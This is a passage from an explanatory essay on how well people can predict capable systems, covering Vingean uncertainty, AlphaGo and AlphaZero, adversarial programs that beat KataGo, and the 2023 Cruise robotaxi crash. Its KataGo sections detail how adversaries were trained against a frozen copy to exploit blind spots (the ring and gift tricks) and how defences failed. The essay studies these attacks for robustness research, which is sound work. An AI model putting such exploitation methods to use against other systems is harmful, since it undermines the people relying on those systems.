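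Another reader, commenting on Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), was not impressed by the ability to predict a result without the steps. Everybody knows that a pinball will end up in the hole, though nobody can easily calculate its path around the bumpers. A good reply in the same discussion was that the chances at each bumper are enough to work out where the ball will end, but with Kasparov one also has to know that he is trying to win. RandomBlue is like the pinball machine because the chances of each move are enough to predict the result.

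### What a surprising move means

Yudkowsky writes that he would groan if Kasparov made a move that Yudkowsky had thought very unlikely, because Kasparov would probably have seen something he had missed. He would be pleased if the random player made the same move.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose the amateur thinks there is a 2% chance that a certain queen sacrifice is sound. She expects Deep Blue to play it 90% of the time if it is sound and 0.1% of the time, through some fault, if it is not. Deep Blue then plays it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

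*P*(sound, given that Deep Blue played it) = (0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.001) ≈ 0.95.

The denominator is her forecast that Deep Blue would play the sacrifice at all, about 1.9%. RandomBlue would therefore also play it 1.9% of the time, whether or not it was sound. If she saw RandomBlue play it, she would still think the sacrifice had only a 2% chance of being sound.

According to Arbital, the difference comes from how Deep Blue selects its moves. It plays a move only if its search ranked that move above all the others, so a move that looked unlikely must have scored much better than the amateur expected. This inference assumes that the search is a good guide to winning and that the program plays the move the search ranks highest. If the amateur puts the chance of a fault at 1% instead of 0.1%, her confidence in the sacrifice drops from 95% to 65%. The inference fails for Deep Blue's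 strange rook move in game 1 of the 1997 match, which came from a bug.

### Forecasting results from a record

The amateur needs some reason to expect Deep Blue to win other than its next few moves, and the most obvious one is its record. Chess federations use the Elo system to turn players' records into ratings. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than the other's, that player's expected score per game is

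*E* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*D*/400</sup>).

A player with a 400-point rating lead has an expected score of 1/1.1, or about 0.91 per game. Because a draw counts as half a point, the player can average 0.91 while winning fewer than 91% of games, for example with 85 wins, 12 draws and 3 losses in 100 games.

The Elo formula uses no information about moves, which helps with a puzzle in Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence*. Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves, and he would guess the same move for either man in any given position, so the puzzle is what he believes when he believes that Kasparov is better. He answers that he expects the game to end in a position that Kasparov has won, and the more strongly he expects this, the better he thinks Kasparov is compared with Mr. G. If Mr. G's rating were 200 points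 lower than Kasparov's, the formula would put Kasparov's expected score at 0.76.

The forecast depends on both players. Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5, whether they are beginners or champions.

An Elo forecast also assumes that future games will resemble the ones that produced the ratings. A rating cannot show that a player has a particular weakness, which matters because some superhuman Go programs have lost to amateurs who knew the programs' weaknesses.

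### Vinge's principle

Arbital uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for what someone faces when she thinks a program is much better than she is at a task. As her estimate of the program's skill rises, she becomes less sure of its exact actions but more sure of their outcome. The term is named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who wanted to write about the first human with artificially increased intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it and told him that neither he nor anyone else could write such a story.

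Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* is only about predicting an agent's actions. In a domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. If an amateur could always predict Deep Blue's moves, she could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves herself. The programmer of a superhuman chess program therefore cannot predict its exact moves without a machine's help.

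The principle may fail in extremely simple, closed domains, because a person may already know the best way to play. In tic-tac-toe, for example, the players can fill the nine squares in at most 362,880 orders, and the game is a draw if neither makes a mistake. An adult can learn to play perfectly, and no program can do better than that. She might still be unable to predict a perfect program's next move, since several moves are often equally good, but she would know that it could not beat her.

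### Does Yampolskiy's proof work?

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) gives a proof by contradiction that nobody can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. If a person could predict them, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

The argument applies only to someone who can predict every decision. Suppose the amateur could predict 95% of a stronger program's moves. Over 40 moves she would get about two wrong, and she would predict the whole game correctly only 13% of the time. If she played by copying her predictions, those two mistakes could easily be enough to lose, so she could predict nearly every move and still be the weaker player.

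Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as the inability to predict specific actions "precisely and consistently", and he accepts that statistical forecasts can still do better than chance. The subtitle of the journal version of *Unpredictability of AI* claims only that nobody can accurately predict *all* the actions of a smarter agent.

Some decisions are easy to predict. If a player in check has only one legal move, a beginner can name it, however strong the player is. Even Yudkowsky, in *Expected Creative Surprises*, guesses that Kasparov is more likely to open by advancing the pawn in front of his king than the one in front of his king's knight, and that he will not allow checkmate on the next move if he can avoid it.

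Another problem, raised in a comment on Arbital's article about Vinge's principle, is that a person could work out Deep Blue's move by doing all its calculations with pencil and paper. The result would only be a move that Deep Blue might have played, since its search was not fully deterministic. At one position a minute, a three-minute search would take about 43,000 years, but Yampolskiy's proof sets no time limit. A clerk who followed the instructions would make the same decisions as the machine without understanding any chess. Either the clerk is as smart as the machine, or making the same decisions is not enough to make someone as smart. The proof can avoid this by requiring the person to predict each decision without a computer, about as fast as the system makes it, but it then becomes a narrower claim about unaided people.

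Engineers can run a copy of a program on a test case to see what it does instead of working it out unaided, but they must first think of the case.

Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will show a particular non-trivial behaviour. People can still settle the question for particular programs. In *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020), he accepts that one can check the source code of a fixed tic-tac-toe program and that such a program is fully controllable, explainable and safe. He also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some processes can be predicted in outline even though predicting them in detail requires simulating every step.

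He concludes that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible, though people can still make AI safer. This follows only if safety depends on predicting individual acts. Deep Blue's safety didn't depend on that, because no chess move could injure anyone. The conclusion is more plausible for a system that can do many kinds of harm, but judging it requires knowing something about the harms as well as the unpredictability.

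### Predictable to whom?

How predictable a program is depends on who or what is predicting it. A grandmaster predicts more of a chess program's moves than a beginner does, and a faster computer may predict nearly all of them. Later computers could do this with Deep Blue's moves, given enough time.

Yampolskiy suggests as a simple rule that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the system. This seems too simple, because weaker players can also be hard to predict. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's *Aiming at the Target* (2008) thought that Kasparov would find a beginner's moves harder to predict than the beginner would find his. Kasparov would expect the beginner to give away a piece sooner or later, but he wouldn't know when. To predict the beginner exactly, he would have to know which mistakes the beginner makes, and he wouldn't know that just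 from being good at chess.

A program may surprise its designer because it plans better than the designer does, makes mistakes, or chooses at random, so surprising behaviour alone is not a sign of great ability. The program's results help to separate these possibilities, because one that often surprises its opponents and keeps winning is probably not choosing at random.

### From skill to result

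According to *Vingean reflection*, the way Deep Blue searched gave its programmers good reason, beyond its record, to believe that it was trying to win and was reasoning effectively.

Yudkowsky uses a drive to the airport to show that this sort of inference requires a known aim, enough ability and a goal that can be reached in that setting. A friend is driving him through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict whether the car will turn left or right at any junction, but he is confident that it will reach the airport. To infer this, he has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, and that his friend plans well enough and knows the city well enough to get there. The airport also has to be reachable, which it won't be if a flood has closed every road.

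A person can sometimes predict the outcome of an agent's actions without predicting the actions themselves, even when the agent is much simpler than the person. One of Yudkowsky's readers gave the example of a thermostat set to 20°C. Its owner can predict the room's temperature but not when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The temperature is predictable because the thermostat keeps correcting it towards a known target and the heating is powerful enough for the room.

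Someone who doesn't know a player's aim can predict much less about the result. Yudkowsky says that if she doesn't know which colour Kasparov is playing, she can't predict whether White or Black will win. She still expects Kasparov to win rather than draw, so she could predict the winning colour once she learned which one he was playing.

An observer can sometimes predict the means without knowing the aim. In an example from Arbital, people find a huge alien machine. They might recognise its superconducting cables as an efficient way to carry electricity without knowing what the electricity is for. They might also guess the aim from what the machine has achieved so far, and expect it to achieve similar things in future. But that guess could be wrong, because several aims can fit the same record. A chess program that overvalues its queen may win a hundred games before it reaches a position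 where keeping the queen loses. Until then, its record may look just like that of a program that aims only to win.

If an agent lacks ability, an observer who knows its aim can tell where it is trying to go but not where it will end up. A driver who wants to reach the airport but has no map may follow a sign for it, and will probably turn back at a dead end. A passenger could reasonably predict both without knowing whether they will arrive in time for the flight.

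Ability does not help an agent whose goal is unreachable. If only the two kings remain on a chessboard, even the strongest program cannot win, and anyone who knows the rules can predict a draw. In less extreme cases, ability still makes some difference. Yudkowsky writes in *Aiming at the Target* that even when a powerful enemy is likely to defeat someone, he expects that person to lose less badly the more intelligent they are. In chess, a strong player may draw from a bad position that a weaker player would lose.

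Bostrom made a much more ambitious inference of this kind in a comment on Vinge's work, which Yampolskiy quotes. He argued that a superintelligence would be very good at making the world fit its values, so people who could work out those values might predict what the world would eventually look like. He suggested starting from the values of the people likely to create it. This assumes that the creators succeed in giving the system their values, in which case its aim is already known. If they fail, the system's great ability makes the forecast worse, because the system will be good at bringing about a different outcome.

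Someone who doesn't know a system's aim and has no measure of its ability may still know its range of action. Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, argued that people could rule out some futures with very advanced AI because the laws of physics forbid them. A chess program's range of action is much narrower. In the example from Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, a novice playing one of the strongest programs can't imagine everything it might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over.

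## AlphaGo, AlphaZero and KataGo

Deep Blue's designers wrote its evaluation function feature by feature. Nobody managed to do this well for Go. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* puts the number of possible board positions at about 10<sup>170</sup>. After decades of work, the best programs still played like human amateurs.

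AlphaGo learned from games how to evaluate board positions. It beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, 4–1 in Seoul.

### How a program learns its evaluation

AlphaGo used two neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of weights that are adjusted automatically during training. Given a position, the policy network assigns a probability to each possible next move, and the value network predicts the winner. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo on games between human experts, then had it play different versions of itself and learn from the results, a method called reinforcement learning.

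Both networks guided the search. Instead of Deep Blue's alpha-beta search, AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search, which adds one position at a time to its tree and spends most of its effort on promising lines. Each pass starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a new position. The program evaluates that position and averages the result into the value of every move that led there. On the way down, it always follows the move *a* with the highest value of

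*Q*(*a*) + *c* × *P*(*a*) × √*N* / (1 + *n*(*a*)).

*Q*(*a*) is the average value found for the move so far, and *P*(*a*) is the policy network's probability for it. *N* is the number of passes that have gone through the position, *n*(*a*) is the number of those that tried the move, and *c* is a constant. The second term is large for moves that the policy network gives a high probability and the search has rarely tried. When time runs out, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

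AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), used no human games. It has a single network with a policy output and a value output. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes its training as a loop. The program plays against itself, using the search to choose its moves. Training then adjusts the policy output towards the moves the search selected, and the value output towards the results of the games. The search usually finds better moves than the policy output does alone, so copying the search improves the network, which in turn improves the next search.

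The makers of such a program know what they trained it to do, but much less about how it does it. If Deep Blue misjudged a position, Campbell could change the value of the feature responsible, but a learned network has no list of named features to adjust. Even a small network that Ju and colleagues trained for Go on a 9-by-9 board has about seven million unlabeled weights. If the program misjudges some kind of position, its developers usually have to change the training and then test whether the mistake is gone.

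### Move 37 and move 78

DeepMind puts the chance of a human playing AlphaGo's move 37 in game 2 at 1 in 10,000. Google's match log, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), records that several of AlphaGo's moves in that game surprised the expert commentators. AlphaGo won the game, and DeepMind says move 37 helped.

Move 37 was remarkable because it was good as well as improbable. A probability of 1 in 10,000 is less remarkable on its own. Suppose a position has 300 legal moves and the policy network gives 250 of them that probability each. The network's probabilities then imply that a human will play one of those 250 moves about once in every forty turns, and nearly all of those moves would be mistakes.

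Bailey points out in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that the move must have scored very well in the search to overcome its low probability. Under the formula, a low probability delays a move but doesn't rule it out. Suppose the policy network gives an ordinary move a probability of 1/2 and a strange move a probability of 1/10,000. Values run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, and both moves start at 0. If the ordinary move's average stays at 0, the search will try it about 5,000 times before it tries the strange one. But if the strange move then turns out to be worth 0.1, the search will keep coming back to it.

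Chance may have played a part too. Bailey notes that AlphaGo's search sampled moves at random, including when it quickly played games out to the end to help evaluate positions. As with Deep Blue, the same program might have played a different move in the same position.

Lee had lost three games in a row when he played move 78 of game 4. DeepMind also puts the probability of this move at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo had been ahead, but it misjudged the position after Lee's move and resigned at move 180.

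The policy network may have caused this mistake in the same way that it makes a search slow to try a move like move 37. A search makes many passes through the current position but far fewer through any position several moves ahead. In the example above, if a future position gets only 1,000 passes, the search will never try a reply with a probability of 1 in 10,000. If AlphaGo's search neglected move 78 in this way, AlphaGo chose its earlier moves without considering Lee's best reply. Aja Huang of the DeepMind team said in June 2016 that the team had patched the weakness and that AlphaGo would now keep its advantage after move 78.

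### One method, three games

The title of the AlphaZero paper calls its algorithm general. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that it is general in that the same search and network design learned Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. All previous strong chess and shogi programs had used alpha-beta search with handwritten knowledge of the game, and AlphaZero beat them using what it had learned by playing itself.

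However, AlphaZero needed separate training for each game. Its general training method produces narrow programs, so the network it learned for shogi cannot play Go well.

This is still an advance on Deep Blue, which, according to Campbell, would have stopped working if someone had slightly changed how a pawn moves. AlphaZero's developers could give it the new rule and retrain it without having to work out what a good position looks like under that rule. Researchers have trained AlphaZero on variants of chess, and others have used the same algorithm for the board games Hex and Gomoku.

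In all these games, two players take turns, both see the whole board, and the rules determine which moves are legal and who has won. AlphaZero's designers had to supply those rules because its search works by trying legal moves. They therefore knew before training began which moves it could make in any such game. They knew less than Deep Blue's designers about how their program would play, because they had not told it what to value apart from winning.

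### What researchers found inside AlphaZero

Researchers can find out what a network has learned by training a probe, a simple model that tries to estimate something, such as the safety of the king, from the network's internal activity. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes recovered many human chess concepts accurately, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game and was never rewarded for playing like a human. Probes could first recover many of these concepts at about the same stage of training when AlphaZero's knowledge of openings was developing rapidly.

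A probe can find only the concepts that researchers think of looking for. It may also find information that the network contains but does not use. Schut and colleagues' 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, describes a test of whether AlphaZero uses such information. The researchers took chess puzzles on known themes and shifted AlphaZero's internal activity in the direction that represented the theme. AlphaZero solved more of the puzzles when they used the directions they had identified most reliably, so those concepts seem to affect its choice of move.

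The published study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, also looked for concepts that humans do not have. The researchers represented a concept as a list of numbers, *v*, which picks out a direction in the network's activity. They took a line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and compared it with a worse line from the same search. If *z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>+</sup> is the network's activity at step *t* of the preferred line and *z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>−</sup> is its activity at the same step of the worse one, they looked for the *v* with the smallest total size, Σ|*v*<sub>*i*</sub>|, for which

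*v* · *z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>+</sup> ≥ *v* · *z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>−</sup> at every step *t*.

Such a *v* represents something that the preferred line has more of throughout. Keeping the total size of *v* small tends to make most of its entries zero, which removes irrelevant information. The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something.

This produced many candidates, and the researchers discarded more than 98% of them. To check that a concept was useful, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right move in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. They counted a concept as new if the patterns of activity from AlphaZero's own games described it better than those from human games did.

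They then tested four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each player tried about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, though one only went from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. The players did better on eight of the thirteen concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

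In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakened the shelter of Black's king. In one continuation, White could then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and have the better position. The same sacrifice would have lost if the pawn had not advanced.

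The study counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so it also shows roughly how well the best human players could predict AlphaZero's individual moves. They matched about a quarter of its moves at first, in positions the researchers had picked partly for their difficulty, and about half after seeing a few examples. They might have done somewhat better if they had been asked to predict AlphaZero's move instead of finding the best one. In the second round, some mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

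Schut and colleagues call their result a proof of concept. They tested only four people, and the puzzles varied in difficulty. They also acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may simply have encouraged the players to look for stranger moves. A comparison group that studied solutions to unrelated puzzles would have helped to show whether the players had actually learned the concepts.

A 2023 study by Shin and colleagues found that human Go players had improved because of the creative moves of superhuman programs. Marc Lanctot, a co-author of the original AlphaGo paper, cites the study in *AI Finds A Way* (2026). A policy network trained on today's human games would presumably give some of those moves a higher probability than one trained on earlier games.

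A concept that a grandmaster can learn may still be hard to describe. Schut and colleagues warn that their own descriptions may miss some of the concepts' depth. Their methods are also designed to find what a program has learned, but the weakness that researchers found in KataGo came from something it had failed to learn.

### The opponent that beat KataGo

KataGo is a free Go program that learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero did. It was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, called an adversary, solely to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). During a game, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

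The adversary learned by playing thousands of games against a frozen copy of KataGo. In ordinary self-play, a program's search predicts the opponent's moves with the program's own network. The adversary's search instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to its weights. The researchers started the adversary from random weights so that it would find KataGo's weaknesses and not just become good at Go, and they gave it stronger versions of KataGo to play as it improved.

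The first adversary to succeed exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early and then passing as well, which ended the game. KataGo seemed to control most of the board, but under the rules it had trained on, the adversary's leftover stones kept much of that area from counting as KataGo's territory. This adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, though its training used only 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost all of the next thousand games.

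They trained another adversary against KataGo with this rule in place, and it found a way to win on the board. The adversary makes a small group of stones, gets KataGo to surround it with a large ring, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically predicted with more than 99% confidence that it would win, and its prediction often collapsed only one move before the capture.

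Searching longer helped KataGo, but not enough to protect it from the second adversary. These are that adversary's results against the ordinary version of KataGo, without the added rule. A visit is one pass of the search.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

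Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best humans. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The last two rows come from only fifty games each, so the true rate in the last row could plausibly be between about 58% and 84%.

The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Elo ratings cannot represent this cycle because they give each player a single number. Based on its 97.3% score against KataGo, the adversary would be rated about 620 points above KataGo and therefore far above every human.

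Training this adversary took about 2,200 days of computation on a V100, a data-centre chip, or 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the strategy from the adversary's game records. Playing without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the strategy as simple enough for an amateur to copy.

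The same method worked on programs the adversary had never trained against. The adversary itself won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Its search still modeled its opponent as KataGo, which presumably explains much of the drop in its win rate. Humans could adapt better, and they used the method to beat both programs and two others, FineArt and Sai.

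### Attempts at a defence

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the trick was already under way. By May 2023, the new version of KataGo won nearly every game against the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary against the new versions, using about 1,150 more days of V100 computation. The retrained adversary won 47% of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different version of the same trick.

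In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences more thoroughly. They counted a defence as successful only if it also stopped new adversaries trained against the defended program.

The first defence was the one KataGo's developers were already using, and by then they had continued it for much longer. The second was a simulated arms race, in which an adversary and a defended copy of KataGo took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The third was a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods. Its main developer had suggested that this might teach it a local test for whether a group is safe, which fails on large rings. The researchers therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly.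 This program won two of three games against professionals.

All three defences failed against new adversaries:

| Defended program | Attack | Search per move | Adversary's wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, December 2023 | a new trick, the "gift" | 512 visits | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 visits | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | ring | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| After nine rounds of the arms race | ring | 65,536 visits | 42% |
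| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 visits | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, the ring attack's 65% success rate against the December 2023 version fell to 27% when KataGo searched with 65,536 visits. A new adversary trained against the winner of the arms race won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

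The gift attack exploits a rule that forbids players from repeating an earlier position. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and expects to capture one back, but the rule forbids the recapture. Tseng and colleagues find this strange because KataGo trained under the rule, and its network's input even marks the moves the rule forbids.

In each round of the arms race, the defended program usually learned to beat the latest adversary more than 95% of the time, and it remained strong against the earlier ones. The next adversary changed the size or position of the ring, or the shape of the stones inside it. Humans see these as the same trick, and a novice can learn to defend against it from a short explanation. The network apparently learned to handle particular rings without learning the general idea.

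The vision transformer result counts against the theory that convolutional networks cause the weakness. The original adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer program at 512 visits, although it had never played that program before. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is responsible, because a program that only plays a copy of itself may never explore the positions that would expose its mistakes. They do not rule out that the problem is more general to neural networks, or that a much deeper transformer would do better.

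Ju and colleagues got a more encouraging result with a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. They started games from 24 positions in which a ring had already formed and played each position thirty times. The original ring adversary beat their purely convolutional network in 70% of these games and the mixed one in 24%. The mixed network also judged more accurately which stones would survive. But they did not train a new adversary against this network, and every defence in Tseng's study looked good until someone trained a new adversary against it. Both networks had learned from a million human games instead of self-play, so the experiment gives little evidence on whether self-play causes the weakness.

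Tseng and colleagues suggest finding attacks with less computation, so that a program can train against many more of them. In their arms race, the attacking side needed 18 times as much computation as the defending side. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or aiming directly for a strategy no opponent can exploit. The latter approach has produced strong programs for poker and for Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces.

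### Why the forecast failed

KataGo's developers knew that it could only place a stone or pass. They also knew its aim, because they had written the search that picks the move with the best estimated prospects of winning. KataGo used the same criterion in the games it lost, but its estimates were badly wrong. A critic could compare it with a chess program that overvalues its queen and say that its real aim was a high score from its network. The developers knew that it chose moves this way, but they did not know which positions the network would misjudge. They could not look this up in the way they could have looked up a queen's value in a chess program.

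They had good reasons to expect KataGo to win. It had an excellent record, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of the many enthusiasts and professionals who had used it since 2019 had discovered the ring trick. In theory, too, idealised versions of self-play converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, so one might hope that a program that had played itself so many times would come close to it. But KataGo's training covered only a tiny part of the game, and its strategy was still far from unexploitable.

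A weakness like this barely shows in a program's record when few opponents know how to exploit it. Suppose KataGo wins 99% of its games against ordinary players and 3% against players who know the trick. If one opponent in a thousand knows it, KataGo's overall win rate is still about 98.9%. The rate would drop to 3% if every opponent knew the trick, and opponents who want to win have a reason to learn it.

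Predicting that the more skilled player will win is also less reliable when the opponent can predict that player's moves. Unlike an amateur facing Deep Blue, the adversary could run KataGo's network and predict many of its replies, which helped it learn to lead KataGo into a lost position. A program may be easier for its designers to check if its moves are easy to predict, but an opponent with a copy can use the same predictions against it.

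KataGo failed in these ways even though it plays only one game, in which the rules are fixed and both players see everything. Tseng and colleagues argue that if developers cannot make a superhuman program robust even here, they will probably find it harder in open-ended settings. Wang and colleagues are more cautious about generalising and say that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. It also helped the researchers greatly that they could practise against a frozen copy of KataGo for as long as they liked. A program that its developer keeps updating, or never lets outsiders run, would be harder to attack in this way. But secrecy gives limited protection if similar programs share a weakness. FineArt's developers have never released its code, yet people beat it with a trick that an adversary had learned by playing against KataGo.

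## A driverless car in San Francisco, October 2023

A chess program has a narrow task and a closed setting, where the rules fix every situation that can arise and the exact effect of every act. KataGo lost from positions that its training had missed, but its developers could have generated any of those positions from the rules of Go. Driving is also a single task, and a car can do little more than steer, speed up and slow down. But no set of rules specifies everything that can happen on a street, and the same act, such as rolling forward twenty feet, can be harmless or cause serious injury depending on what is around or under the car.

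On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had just thrown into its path. The taxi stopped, then drove on with her underneath. It belonged to Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors (GM). Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators. It filed both firms' reports with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). The reports are detailed, but Cruise paid for them, and Stanford CIS (2024) notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that its analysis is heavily redacted.

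### The crash

At about 9:29 p.m., the Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were side by side on Cyril Magnin Street, waiting at a red light to continue south across Market Street. When the light turned green, both crossed the intersection. On the far side, a woman was crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She had passed through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's.

Exponent reconstructed what happened next from the car's cameras and sensors. The times are in seconds before or after the Cruise car hit her.

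| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 21.7 mph without braking. |
| −1.17 | She separates from the Nissan after tumbling over its hood and roof. |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane. |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer to the right. |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at about 18.6 mph. |
| +0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her. |
| +1.78 | It stops for less than a tenth of a second. |
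| +1.83 | It moves off again to pull over, and reaches 7.7 mph. |
| +5.8 | Its software registers a mismatch between the wheels and orders an immediate stop. |
| +8.8 | It comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet. |

The Nissan's driver fled. The woman had multiple traumatic injuries.

Exponent thinks a human driver would probably have hit her too. To miss her, the car would have had to start braking 0.78 seconds before the impact, just as she landed. Drivers typically take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react even to a hazard they expect.

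The software correctly identified and tracked both the woman and the Nissan, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But it used those predictions only to check whether either would enter the car's path. It did not predict what might happen to the woman if the Nissan hit her. An attentive driver might have slowed down on seeing the two about to collide, although Exponent notes that some reasonable drivers would not have noticed in time.

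### Why the car moved again

Cruise's designers had planned for collisions. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car would either stay where it was or pull over, depending on what it had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Pulling over is often sensible, because another car may hit one stopped in a traffic lane, but it is the wrong thing to do when someone is under the car.

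The software used its tracking data from just before the collision to work out where the impact had been. The woman was lying so low that the car's lidar, which measures distance with lasers, could detect only her raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact and responded by trying to pull over into the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the edge of the lane in the wrong place, so it drove forward to look for an acceptable place to stop.

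Her feet and lower legs stayed in view of one of the car's cameras the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but did not identify or track them. The car finally stopped because its left rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction.

Exponent found no sign of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. The car did what it was designed to do in a situation its designers had not foreseen. They had given it a local specification, a rule that named an action for each type of collision. Such a rule could be reasonable for every type listed and still cause harm if the software misclassified a collision.

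Exponent says that an alert driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without finding out what. A human driver wouldn't have needed to know where the impact was, because being unsure what is under the car is a reason to stay put. Designers could make a driverless car follow the same rule, but more cars would then stop in traffic after minor bumps and stay there.

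Another of Cruise's protective features had already contributed to a crash. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), reproduced by the AI Incident Database, describes a car that was turning left across oncoming traffic. The feature made the car brake hard to avoid a severe frontal collision, and it was hit while turning. Cruise said this had happened once in more than 123,560 such driverless turns.

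### The end of Cruise

Cruise's staff did not know at first what the car had done. At 12:16 a.m., its press team drafted a statement saying that the car had stopped as soon as it hit the woman. At 3:45 a.m., an engineer who had looked at the car's data told colleagues that it had moved again. By the time Cruise met regulators later that day, more than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged her.

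Cruise tried to show those regulators the full video but did not tell them about the dragging, and poor internet connections probably kept some of them from seeing it. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no evidence that Cruise had meant to mislead them.

On 24 October, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). The DMV had accused Cruise of not disclosing the car's second movement. One of its legal grounds was that the cars were not safe for the public, according to CBS News' *California DMV suspends permits for Cruise driverless robotaxis*. Two days later, Cruise stopped its driverless cars everywhere, and in November it recalled the software in all 950 of them. Cruise said that with the new version, the car would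 have stayed where it was.

The chief executive of Cruise, GM's robotaxi company, resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, closed its investigation in January 2025. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) notes that Cruise had ceased business operations by then.

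The suspension was partly about candour, so the software alone does not explain the end of Cruise. But the software did have a defect that Cruise had not found in five million miles of driving. After about three weeks of searching its driving records and running simulations, Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury would happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. If that is right, a fleet with this defect had between a 61% and a 95% chance of covering five million miles without such a collision, so a clean record over that distance would have been weak evidence that the defect was absent.

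### How well people can predict a fleet's crash rate

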